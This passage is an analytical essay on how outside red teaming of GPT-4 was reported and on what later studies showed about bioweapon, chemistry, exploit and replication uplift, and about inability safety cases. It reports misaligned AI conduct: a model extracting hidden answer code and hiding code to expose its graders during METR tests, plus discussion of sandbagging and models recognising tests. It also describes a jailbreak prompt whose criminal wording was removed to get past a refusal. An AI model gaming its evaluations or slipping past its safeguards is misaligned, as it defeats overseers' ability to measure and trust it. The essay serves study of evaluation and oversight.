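Soon afterwards, the staff running the red team called him to a video meeting, told him that talking to people had been inappropriate, and removed him from the project. He later worked out that another tester had reported him. He thought this person feared that word of such a powerful model would speed up the race between AI companies. The board member then told him that the team had accused him of "indiscretions", and that the board member would pursue the matter internally.

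OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, because Labenz had discussed an unreleased product with people outside the company, and most companies would object to that whatever the motive. But the board was meant to oversee OpenAI, and a board member who had never used GPT-4 depended on others to describe it. If Labenz's account is accurate, the staff he had complained about also told the board member how to regard him. OpenAI could have barred testers from talking to outsiders and still given them an approved way to reach the board.

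The account comes from Labenz alone, and he did not name the board member. OpenAI does not appear to have given its own version in public. Labenz told the story in November 2023, days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The dismissal does not confirm his account. Labenz himself thought that his complaint had at most raised an early doubt, and Rob Wiblin, who hosted the rebroadcast, cautioned that journalists who had investigated the dismissal did not think a specific dispute about safety had caused it.

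### An example that still worked

Labenz also followed up on one of his submissions after the launch. During the red teaming, he had written a prompt that told GPT-4 to play a criminal tricking someone into revealing private information. He made the criminal purpose obvious so that a model with working safeguards would refuse. GPT-4-early complied, and he reported the result to OpenAI in the format it had requested from testers.

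According to Labenz, the launch version and the June 2023 version both still complied with the same prompt. He repeated the test after each update and emailed OpenAI the result. OpenAI thanked him and said the feedback was useful. In November 2023 it released GPT-4 Turbo, which refused the original prompt but complied with a rewording that left out the openly criminal language.

In the card, OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, and it told Murgia the same. That statement and Labenz's account can both be true, because training can make refusals much more common without covering every request. A single prompt also can't show how often the safeguards failed. Still, OpenAI should have retested such a blatant example from its own red team before the launch. Labenz suspected that OpenAI had never turned it into a test the model had to pass.

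OpenAI may have relied on monitoring to catch people who used GPT-4 this way, and the system card describes its monitoring, including automated detection and bans for repeat offenders. Labenz asked whether OpenAI had a system that would detect this kind of fraud on a large scale, and said he got no answer. OpenAI could have reported how many of the testers' submissions still worked on GPT-4-launch without printing any of them, so that readers would know whether his example was a rare oversight or one of hundreds.

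### Changes to the card after publication

OpenAI has edited the card since March 2023, as the reference to DALL-E 3 makes clear. The first version of the technical report, dated 15 March 2023, includes the card as it stood at the launch. The two texts differ in these ways:

| Passage | First version | Current copy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own testing on 10 March 2023 | Absent | Two sentences |
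| Inconsistent refusals in Morse code, including requests for DALL-E 3 images | Absent | One paragraph |
| List of risks explored | Eleven entries | Twelve, with "Interactions with other systems" added |
| Weapons findings | Present | Same findings, with small corrections to the language |

The sentence about new biochemical substances is identical in both, so OpenAI did not rewrite its weapons findings after White's interview, which would have been the most important change.

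The new paragraph on Morse code is an improvement because it discloses a fault and thanks Shane Jones, the software engineer who first identified it publicly. But OpenAI put no revision date at the front of the current copy and did not mark the new passages. The text still refers to "today's deployment", as though all of it dated from the launch. Someone who cites the current copy as a record of what OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 would wrongly imply that the original card reported the tests of 10 March. A dated list of changes would have prevented this.

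### How strong is OpenAI's defence?

Publishing weapons findings can help attackers as well as the public. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with the red teaming on non-proliferation and national security, said the aim was "to balance informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors". This is a convincing reason to withhold prompts, answers and the names of compounds, but not the number of testers, the dates or the model versions, none of which would help anyone build a weapon.

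The card was also unusually open for its time, and some of its contents were inconvenient for OpenAI. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might intensify competition between AI developers. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce this effect, and OpenAI published that prediction in the card when it released the model. The card also included ways of getting harmful content out of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI would have left these out if it had cared only about its image.

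OpenAI's defenders can also point to public criticism from two testers, which suggests that OpenAI had not silenced them. Aviv Ovadya told Marketplace the month GPT-4 launched that the economic incentives to slow down the development of such systems "aren't there". He also said it was not enough to leave decisions to companies that were trying to be responsible, and suggested that a representative sample of the public should help decide what they release. Roya Pakzad told Murgia that even later versions of GPT-4 showed overt stereotypes about marginalised groups.

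But Labenz kept quiet about his example for more than a year. He didn't want to encourage crime, and he worried about his company, Waymark, which OpenAI featured on its website. After what he called "a little bit of tit for tat" from OpenAI, he had little desire for more. Other testers may have had similar reasons to hold back, particularly if they hoped for more paid work or early access to the next model. Some testers were able to criticize publicly, but their criticism doesn't show how much the others left out.

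John Burden, the Cambridge researcher who praised the card's openness, also warned that internal testing can create pressure to "shove things under the rug". There is no proof that OpenAI did this with GPT-4. Outsiders have the best chance of comparing a tester's account with OpenAI's in the cases of White's compound and Labenz's example, but even there the evidence is limited.

### Standards and pledges since 2025

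Heather Frase, a red team member who had tested whether GPT-4 could aid crimes, proposed a partial remedy in 2023. She told Murgia that there should be a public ledger of incidents involving language models, similar to the systems for reporting cybersecurity problems and consumer fraud.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) developed this idea further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Finally, they called for a shared system to pass each report to everyone it might affect. Such a system might have helped Labenz, whose emails went only to OpenAI. Legal protection would not have kept him on the red team, though, because OpenAI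 ended his access rather than suing him.

McCaslin and colleagues' 2025 STREAM checklist covers the developer's summary, including several of the harmless details missing from OpenAI's account of the weapons testing. The checklist is voluntary, and even a complete report can be selective if the developer chooses which tests to include.

Outside evaluators' access is changing faster. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI has since reached agreements with four organisations, but critics say the assessors' access is narrow.

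An assessor inside the company could in principle read the original reports and logs, see which reported problems the company had fixed, and compare all of this with a draft of the system card. No outsider could do that for GPT-4. Whether such access helps the public will depend on the contracts, especially on whether assessors can publish a disagreement without the company's approval and keep their access afterwards.

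## Did later tests of GPT-4 confirm the findings?

Outsiders can't rerun the expert campaign, because OpenAI never released the early versions of GPT-4 or the testers' logs. But researchers have since tested some of the same abilities with control groups or better tools. Their results support OpenAI's conclusion about autonomous replication and weaken its conclusion about exploits. Most of the weapons findings remain unsettled.

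### OpenAI's trial with 100 people

In January 2024 OpenAI published a comparison with an internet baseline, which the campaign had lacked. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4.

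Each participant worked alone on the same five research tasks in random order. Each task covered one stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks, and its specialists marked the answers on ten-point scales without knowing who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, but OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the model's long answers, since people using a search engine don't write down every detail they find. Innovation scores were low in every group. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

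The experts and students used different models, so the gap between their gains can't be attributed to expertise alone. Students used the equivalent of gpt-4-0613, the public version from June 2023, and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts'. The research-only version was a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4-early, though not the same model. Neither group could use GPT-4 with browsing or data-analysis tools.

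This trial also comes closest to testing the system card's claim that GPT-4 saved weapons testers "several hours" in some cases. It found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time for experts or students. But the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each on average, so they were too short to show a saving of several hours. The red teamers' questions presumably took much longer to research, so the claim could still be true.

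The trial casts more doubt on the reasoning behind the claim. OpenAI had called GPT-4's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information a key risk. Its researchers later reported that such information was easier to find than they had expected, and that detailed methods were already "just a quick internet search away". If people can already find this information by searching, GPT-4 can't add much.

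### Was the correction a mistake?

A statistical test at the usual 5 per cent level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect, so a researcher who runs dozens of tests should expect a few. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks for two kinds of participant. If it counted all 50 comparisons, each would have had to reach 0.1 per cent, a threshold that only a very large effect could meet with 25 people in a group.

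Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He wrote that it suits researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI was asking one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

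Marcus is right about this. It would have been better if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure in advance, but it's hard to think of a more natural choice. The correction also makes a real effect easier to miss, and OpenAI wrote that missing an effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm in studying a model's risks.

Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compared this to tossing five tails in a row, a one in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the results aren't independent in the way coin tosses are. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain a few stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on all five. He also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. Even if GPT-4 made no difference,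 a split at least that favourable to the model would occur about 17 per cent of the time.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that even "mild uplift" might overstate the result, because the trial measured access to information and not the creation of a threat. Both criticisms can be correct. GPT-4 probably did help experts write somewhat better answers, but nobody has shown how much a gain of 0.88 points would help someone in a laboratory, and OpenAI said it didn't know.

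### RAND's planning exercise

RAND, a US research organisation, had published its own study the same month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of three researchers played malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models, for a total of 12 teams.

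Every team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Across all teams, that allowed at most 2,880 hours, more than the upper estimate of 2,000 for all the outside experts in the GPT-4 campaign. Four specialists in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. RAND combined the biological score *b* and the operational score *o* into a viability score, √(*b* × *o*), which penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. For example, a plan scoring 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while one scoring 3 and 3 gets 3.

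Teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023.

That conclusion is too strong for 12 plans. The researchers acknowledged that their sample could detect a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. OpenAI used a different scale, but RAND could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one OpenAI's experts showed. Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored lowest and third lowest, despite having a model. Another extra team, experienced at getting around safeguards,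 scored highest, but mostly by reading academic papers. Fewer specialists scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' marks.

It's also unclear whether RAND tested GPT-4, because Mouton and colleagues called the models "LLM A" and "LLM B" and chose not to attribute results to named products. Both models had their safeguards on, and LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the internet. The study therefore tested what a team could get from a public chatbot, whereas OpenAI's experts had often used a version with few safeguards.

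The teams' comments still help judge the campaign's claim about speed, because RAND gave the teams time for serious research. One team said its model "just saves time" and offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. Another thought its model might even have slowed the team down, because the answers needed checking. OpenAI's weapons testers could have had either experience.

### From the keyboard to the laboratory

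A good written answer is only a small part of what someone needs for laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether language models helped people do the work itself (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants practised harmless versions of skills that scientists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

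The main result was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent) succeeded.

The success rate with models was thus 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of people would succeed with the internet alone, the trial is compatible with models lowering that rate to about 1.6 per cent or raising it to about 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

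Other measures slightly favour the models. On cell culture, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, and estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as for the main result, so this analysis is no better at ruling out a large benefit, though it makes a large drop in success look less likely. The researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and it depends on assumptions about how the tasks relate to one another.

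People with access to models first requested materials sooner, but took about as long as people without access to request the right ones. The models had often given them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI had warned of similar errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Participants in this study could choose models from the GPT-4 series, but they also had stronger ones such as o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through, so the study did not test GPT-4 itself. The stronger models probably helped novices at least as much as GPT-4 would have, so the result makes a dramatic effect from GPT-4 on novices' laboratory work less likely. The result doesn't apply to trained chemists and biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong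 and colleagues warned that their results might not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Novices do much better with models on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent, and their odds of a correct answer to 4.16 times those of people without models. On one test, which asked for long answers about virology, the two groups did about equally well. An expert who judged GPT-4 by its written answers, as OpenAI's testers did, could therefore have assessed those answers correctly and still overestimated how much they would help a beginner in the laboratory.

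### GPT-4 with chemistry tools

The campaign's most worrying chemistry result came from connecting GPT-4 to other software. A team that included Andrew White soon tested a similar setup more systematically. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting Large Language Models with Chemistry Tools*, built ChemCrow, a system that gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools for jobs such as searching the literature, planning a synthesis and checking safety information. They posted a first version of the paper in April 2023, weeks after GPT-4's launch, so they were probably using a model close to the one OpenAI had released.

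The researchers gave ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 the same 14 tasks and asked chemists to grade the results. The chemists preferred ChemCrow overall, particularly for chemical accuracy on harder tasks. Plain GPT-4 did well on a few famous compounds whose syntheses it could have memorised. When another copy of GPT-4 did the grading, it tended to give higher scores to plain GPT-4's answers, which were fluent and complete but often wrong. This is a good reason to have chemists rather than a classifier judge answers about chemistry.

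ChemCrow also planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, which an automated laboratory then made. In another demonstration, it trained a separate statistical model on existing data and used it to pick a candidate, helping chemists find a new coloured compound with roughly the property they wanted.

These results support the system card's demonstration that tools made GPT-4 considerably more useful to a chemist. They also make it risky to read much into the statement that testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances. With tools and a chemist's help, it could contribute to finding a new substance, at least a harmless one such as a dye. The results do not show that it could help find a weapon, and White's claim about a nerve agent remains unverified.

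ChemCrow is not an independent check, because White had been on the red team. The researchers also used only 14 tasks, which they chose themselves, and a model with chemistry software would be expected to beat one without it. A fairer comparison for judging uplift would have been a chemist using the same software without GPT-4.

### Exploiting known vulnerabilities

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in code but performed poorly at building exploits for them. A year after the launch, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported a very different result in *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet fixed.

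The researchers connected GPT-4 to a short program that let it browse the web, run commands and edit files. They gave it the public descriptions of 15 vulnerabilities in real software and up to five attempts to exploit each one in a test environment. GPT-4 succeeded at least once on 13 of them, or 87 per cent, and about 40 per cent of its individual attempts worked. GPT-3.5, several open-weight models and two common security scanners exploited none of them.

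When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15. It was much better at using a known flaw than at finding one, which fits the system card's description of it as limited against new vulnerabilities. But the study weakens the card's specific finding that GPT-4 did poorly on flaws that testers had already identified.

There are good objections to the headline figure. The sample of 15 vulnerabilities is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for 13 successes runs from about 62 to 96 per cent. That interval doesn't account for how the researchers chose the vulnerabilities, many of which were in fairly obscure open-source web software. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that working exploits for many of the vulnerabilities were already online. A model that can search the web might have found and followed one instead of working out its own. The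 researchers understandably withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request, but this made the result hard for others to check.

The two tests also aren't directly comparable. Fang and colleagues probably used a later version of GPT-4, and their system had tools and repeated attempts that OpenAI's security testers may not have had. OpenAI didn't report which flaws its testers tried, so those may have been harder. The testers may have been entirely right about what they saw, but anyone who took the card to mean that GPT-4 would be of little use for exploiting published flaws would have been badly wrong a year later.

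### Autonomous replication

Later tests agree most closely with the campaign's findings on autonomy. Before the launch, the Alignment Research Center's team found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. Later in 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks related to the same ability to four agents built on versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

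This result is better documented than the one in the system card because it breaks the ability into tasks that readers can examine one by one. Failure on several necessary steps is good evidence that the model couldn't complete the whole chain. It doesn't show how far the model was from having the ability, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their tests were not enough to rule it out for near-future models. The same organisation ran both sets of tests, so any weakness in its methods may have affected both. In METR's 2024 experiments, more tools and better prompts did little to improve GPT-4's results on other tasks, which makes it less likely that the team had overlooked an easy improvement.

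### The claims compared

The verdicts in the table concern the original claims about GPT-4, not what newer models can do. "Undecided" means either that nobody ran a close enough test or that the results were too imprecise.

| Claim from the campaign | Later result | Verdict | What prevents a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 saved weapons testers several hours in some cases | OpenAI's trial found no time saving, and RAND's teams gave mixed accounts | Undecided | OpenAI's tasks took about half an hour, and RAND did not name its models |
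| GPT-4 could put hard-to-find weapons information in a form non-experts can understand | Students gained 0.25 points in accuracy, which was not significant, and much of the information was easy to find | Weakened | The students knew some biology and faced refusals |
| Weapons answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use | Mouton and colleagues' teams had to check answers, and Hong and colleagues found frequent errors in DNA sequences and reagents | Partly supported | RAND's models were unnamed, and most of Hong's were newer than GPT-4 |
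| With tools, GPT-4 could help a chemist find and buy alternative compounds | Chemists preferred GPT-4 with tools on most tasks | Supported | White worked on both, and the later tasks were harmless |
| Testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances | GPT-4 with tools helped to find a new harmless compound | Undecided | No one published a test of the same task, and OpenAI did not define "new" |
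| GPT-4 performed poorly at building exploits | Fang and colleagues' agent exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities | Weakened | Later version, better tools, and possibly easier flaws |
| GPT-4 was ineffective at autonomous replication | Kinniment and colleagues' agents completed only the easiest tasks | Supported | Same organisation, with different tasks and less human help |

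## What would it take to rule a dangerous capability out?

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it couldn't do serious harm even if someone asked it to and there were no safeguards. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists it with three others that developers may need as models become more powerful. A control argument relies on safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving well even though it could do harm, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. The inability argument is the simplest, and it depends on null findings.

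### From a threat to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They wrote it as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. They start with a threat, which consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a "technical non-expert" uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

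Nobody can safely test directly whether a model helps non-experts carry out real cyberattacks, so the developer chooses substitute tasks, such as hacking puzzles that involve finding a string of text hidden in a computer system. The developer also needs a threshold, such as what a "cybersecurity apprentice" can do. If non-experts using the model still can't match an apprentice, the developer concludes that the model doesn't help them enough to matter. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest threats, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

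The conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

1. The tasks stand for the threat, so that a model that fails them would also fail to help a real attacker.
2. The testers got about as much out of the model as the best attacker they are worried about could.
3. The tested model is the one the developer releases, or is at least as capable.
4. The model did not hold back during the tests.
5. The developer fixed the threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise it could set the threshold just above whatever the model scored.

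Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59 per cent sure that all five hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If a premise fails, the model may still be harmless, but the tests no longer show that it is. Goemans and colleagues treated each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggested that assigning probabilities would give a more measured picture.

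### How the GPT-4 campaign compares

OpenAI did not present the GPT-4 system card as a safety case, and few people were making safety cases for language models in 2023. But OpenAI did conclude that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of autonomous replication, and readers could easily draw similar conclusions from the null findings on weapons and exploits.

| Premise | ARC's replication tests | Weapons and cybersecurity testing |
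|---|---|---|
| Tasks stand for the threat | Partly met, with tests of several necessary steps | Partly met, but OpenAI published no list of tasks |
| Elicitation matched a capable attacker's | Partly met, with tools and human help but no fine-tuning | Unknown for most testers |
| Tested model was the released one | Not met | Unclear, because OpenAI rarely named the version |
| Model did not hold back | Not addressed | Not addressed, and some versions refused requests |
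| Threshold fixed beforehand | None published | None published |

The weapons testing covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI noted that information is only one of the "ingredients" an attacker needs, along with restricted materials and laboratory equipment. Testing the information a language model can supply was sensible, but the results can't show how much an attacker who lacks the other ingredients would gain from better information.

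The difference between versions mattered for replication. When Kinniment and colleagues ran their own tasks later in 2023, GPT-4-launch completed three more of them than GPT-4-early. It still failed the hard ones, so OpenAI's conclusion held, but ARC could not have known that from the versions it had.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, was probably the testers' smallest problem. To sandbag, a model has to work out that it is being tested and that a poor result would serve some purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought even the leading models of late 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this. A GPT-4 tester was much more likely to mistake an ordinary refusal for inability than to be misled by sandbagging.

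The lack of published thresholds is harder to excuse. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case built on "red lines", abilities that the developer must show the model lacks, though it doesn't claim the sketch would be sufficient. OpenAI never said how many working exploits GPT-4 would have had to produce for the company to postpone the launch, so readers can't tell how close the model came to that threshold. OpenAI's staff told Nathan Labenz that they had a plan they couldn't share. It may have included thresholds, but outsiders can't use thresholds they haven't seen to interpret the results.

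### What a null finding is worth

Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 20 per cent chance of having some dangerous capability. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have it. Testers who detect it half the time would find it in 100 of those and miss it in the other 100. Assuming they never raise a false alarm, they would also report nothing for the 800 models that lack it. That makes 900 null findings, of which 100, or about 11 per cent, are wrong.

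If the testers detected the capability 95 per cent of the time, they would miss it in only 10 models. They would then report 810 null findings, and about 1 per cent of these would be wrong.

In general, if *p* is the probability before testing and *d* is the detection rate, the probability that the model has the capability despite a null finding is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Detection rate | Chance that the capability exists after a null finding, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
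|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% |
| 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the right starting probability for GPT-4. But they show that a null finding from weak testing should barely change the estimated risk, and that lowering the estimate to one in 1,000 takes extremely good testing. The GPT-4 campaign never estimated its detection rate, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies.

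Testing an earlier version of a model lowers the chance of detecting an ability in the released one. Suppose testers would find an ability 95 per cent of the time if the version they tested had it, but there is only a 70 per cent chance that an ability of the released model was already present in that version. The detection rate is then about 67 per cent. If the probability that the released model has the ability was 20 per cent before testing, a null finding lowers it to about 8 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if testers had used the released version.

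A second team helps only if it doesn't share the first team's blind spots. If each team has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a capability that is present, and the teams miss things independently, a second null finding lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 11 per cent to about 6 per cent. If both teams use the same prompts and fail for the same reason, the probability stays at 11 per cent, however many hours the second team works.

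A developer could at least roughly estimate the detection rate. It could train a harmless hidden skill, such as solving an obscure kind of puzzle, into a test version of the model and count how many testers discover it. Or it could have two teams search separately and compare their lists. If the first team finds 20 problems, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the first team has found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it detects about 67 per cent of problems. This estimate is probably too high, because both teams will tend to find the obvious problems. OpenAI had reports from dozens of testers and could have tried a similar comparison, but it published none.

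### Can testing set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show the least a model can do but not the most. Their main reason is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance, so the size of the elicitation gap is always unknown. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

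On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone who had used the 5 per cent result to argue that the model was safe would have been wrong. This example is extreme and covers only one type of flaw. METR's extra work on its GPT-4 agent produced a much smaller gain on general tasks.

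Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model can learn from its prompt. A model that narrowly fails each step of a dangerous task might manage them all once an attacker pastes in the right reference material. Testers can also only check for dangers they have thought of. Open-ended probing like OpenAI's helps, but finding one unexpected danger doesn't show there are no others.

Barnett and Thiergart are less absolute about misuse. Testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from a model; they don't have to discover everything it can do. Developers can give testers advantages, such as fine-tuning and a version that doesn't refuse, but these last only while attackers can't get the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that testers could match a government with its own specialists, and they think it extremely likely that current tests miss important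 threats or fail to draw out what models can do.

Testers can still set a useful upper limit. If skilled testers with fine-tuning can't get a model to build a working exploit, an amateur who can only type prompts probably can't either. A claim about that amateur, that model and the tools available this year is much easier to support than a claim that the model lacks the ability altogether. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a research paper's claim about capability is really a claim about one testing set-up if it leaves out the elicitation.

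Some developers now accept this in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolding, and for fine-tuning the model if the company will release its weights. Even then, the framework treats the result of any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's capabilities.

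Autonomous replication is harder to rule out, because the model itself would be using its abilities and might use some that no tester had found. This was a fairly remote worry with GPT-4, because it failed at basic steps even when ARC's researchers helped. The worry is more serious with models that can do most of the steps.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2024 Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, said during a retrieval test that someone might have inserted a sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Later models recognise tests often enough for researchers to measure how well they do so. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, choosing the questions that worked best for that model.

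The main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors.

These scores don't show that the models behave differently in tests. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which may have prompted suspicion, and could not check whether the answers were honest. Their transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. How test-like a transcript seemed also depended on which model had produced it, which accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in one experiment.

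Researchers have also looked for the distinction in models' internal activity rather than their answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on this activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Test questions often look different from everyday requests, so the classifier may partly be detecting their style, but a model could pick up on the same differences.

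Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most when the test is about its conduct. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a Claude 4.6 model commented so often on being tested that Apollo Research concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. In tests of ability, the danger is that a model recognises the test and does badly on purpose, though it may also recognise the test and try its best.

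Fine-tuning offers some protection against sandbagging. If a model is hiding its skill at finding software flaws, training it on hundreds of solved examples should make the skill hard to keep hidden. But the examples may be poor, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

### Eleven hours or 270?

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that much better access doesn't guarantee a usable answer. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited written reasoning. ARC had none of these for GPT-4's final version, so METR was much better placed to satisfy the premises about versions and elicitation.

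METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. But METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

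| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair. But the model might have succeeded honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, in which case a failure would underestimate it. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest would put it far beyond anything METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any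 of the three estimates robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable judgement, but it depended partly on the developer's own numbers, and extrapolating from a trend would miss a model that departed from it.

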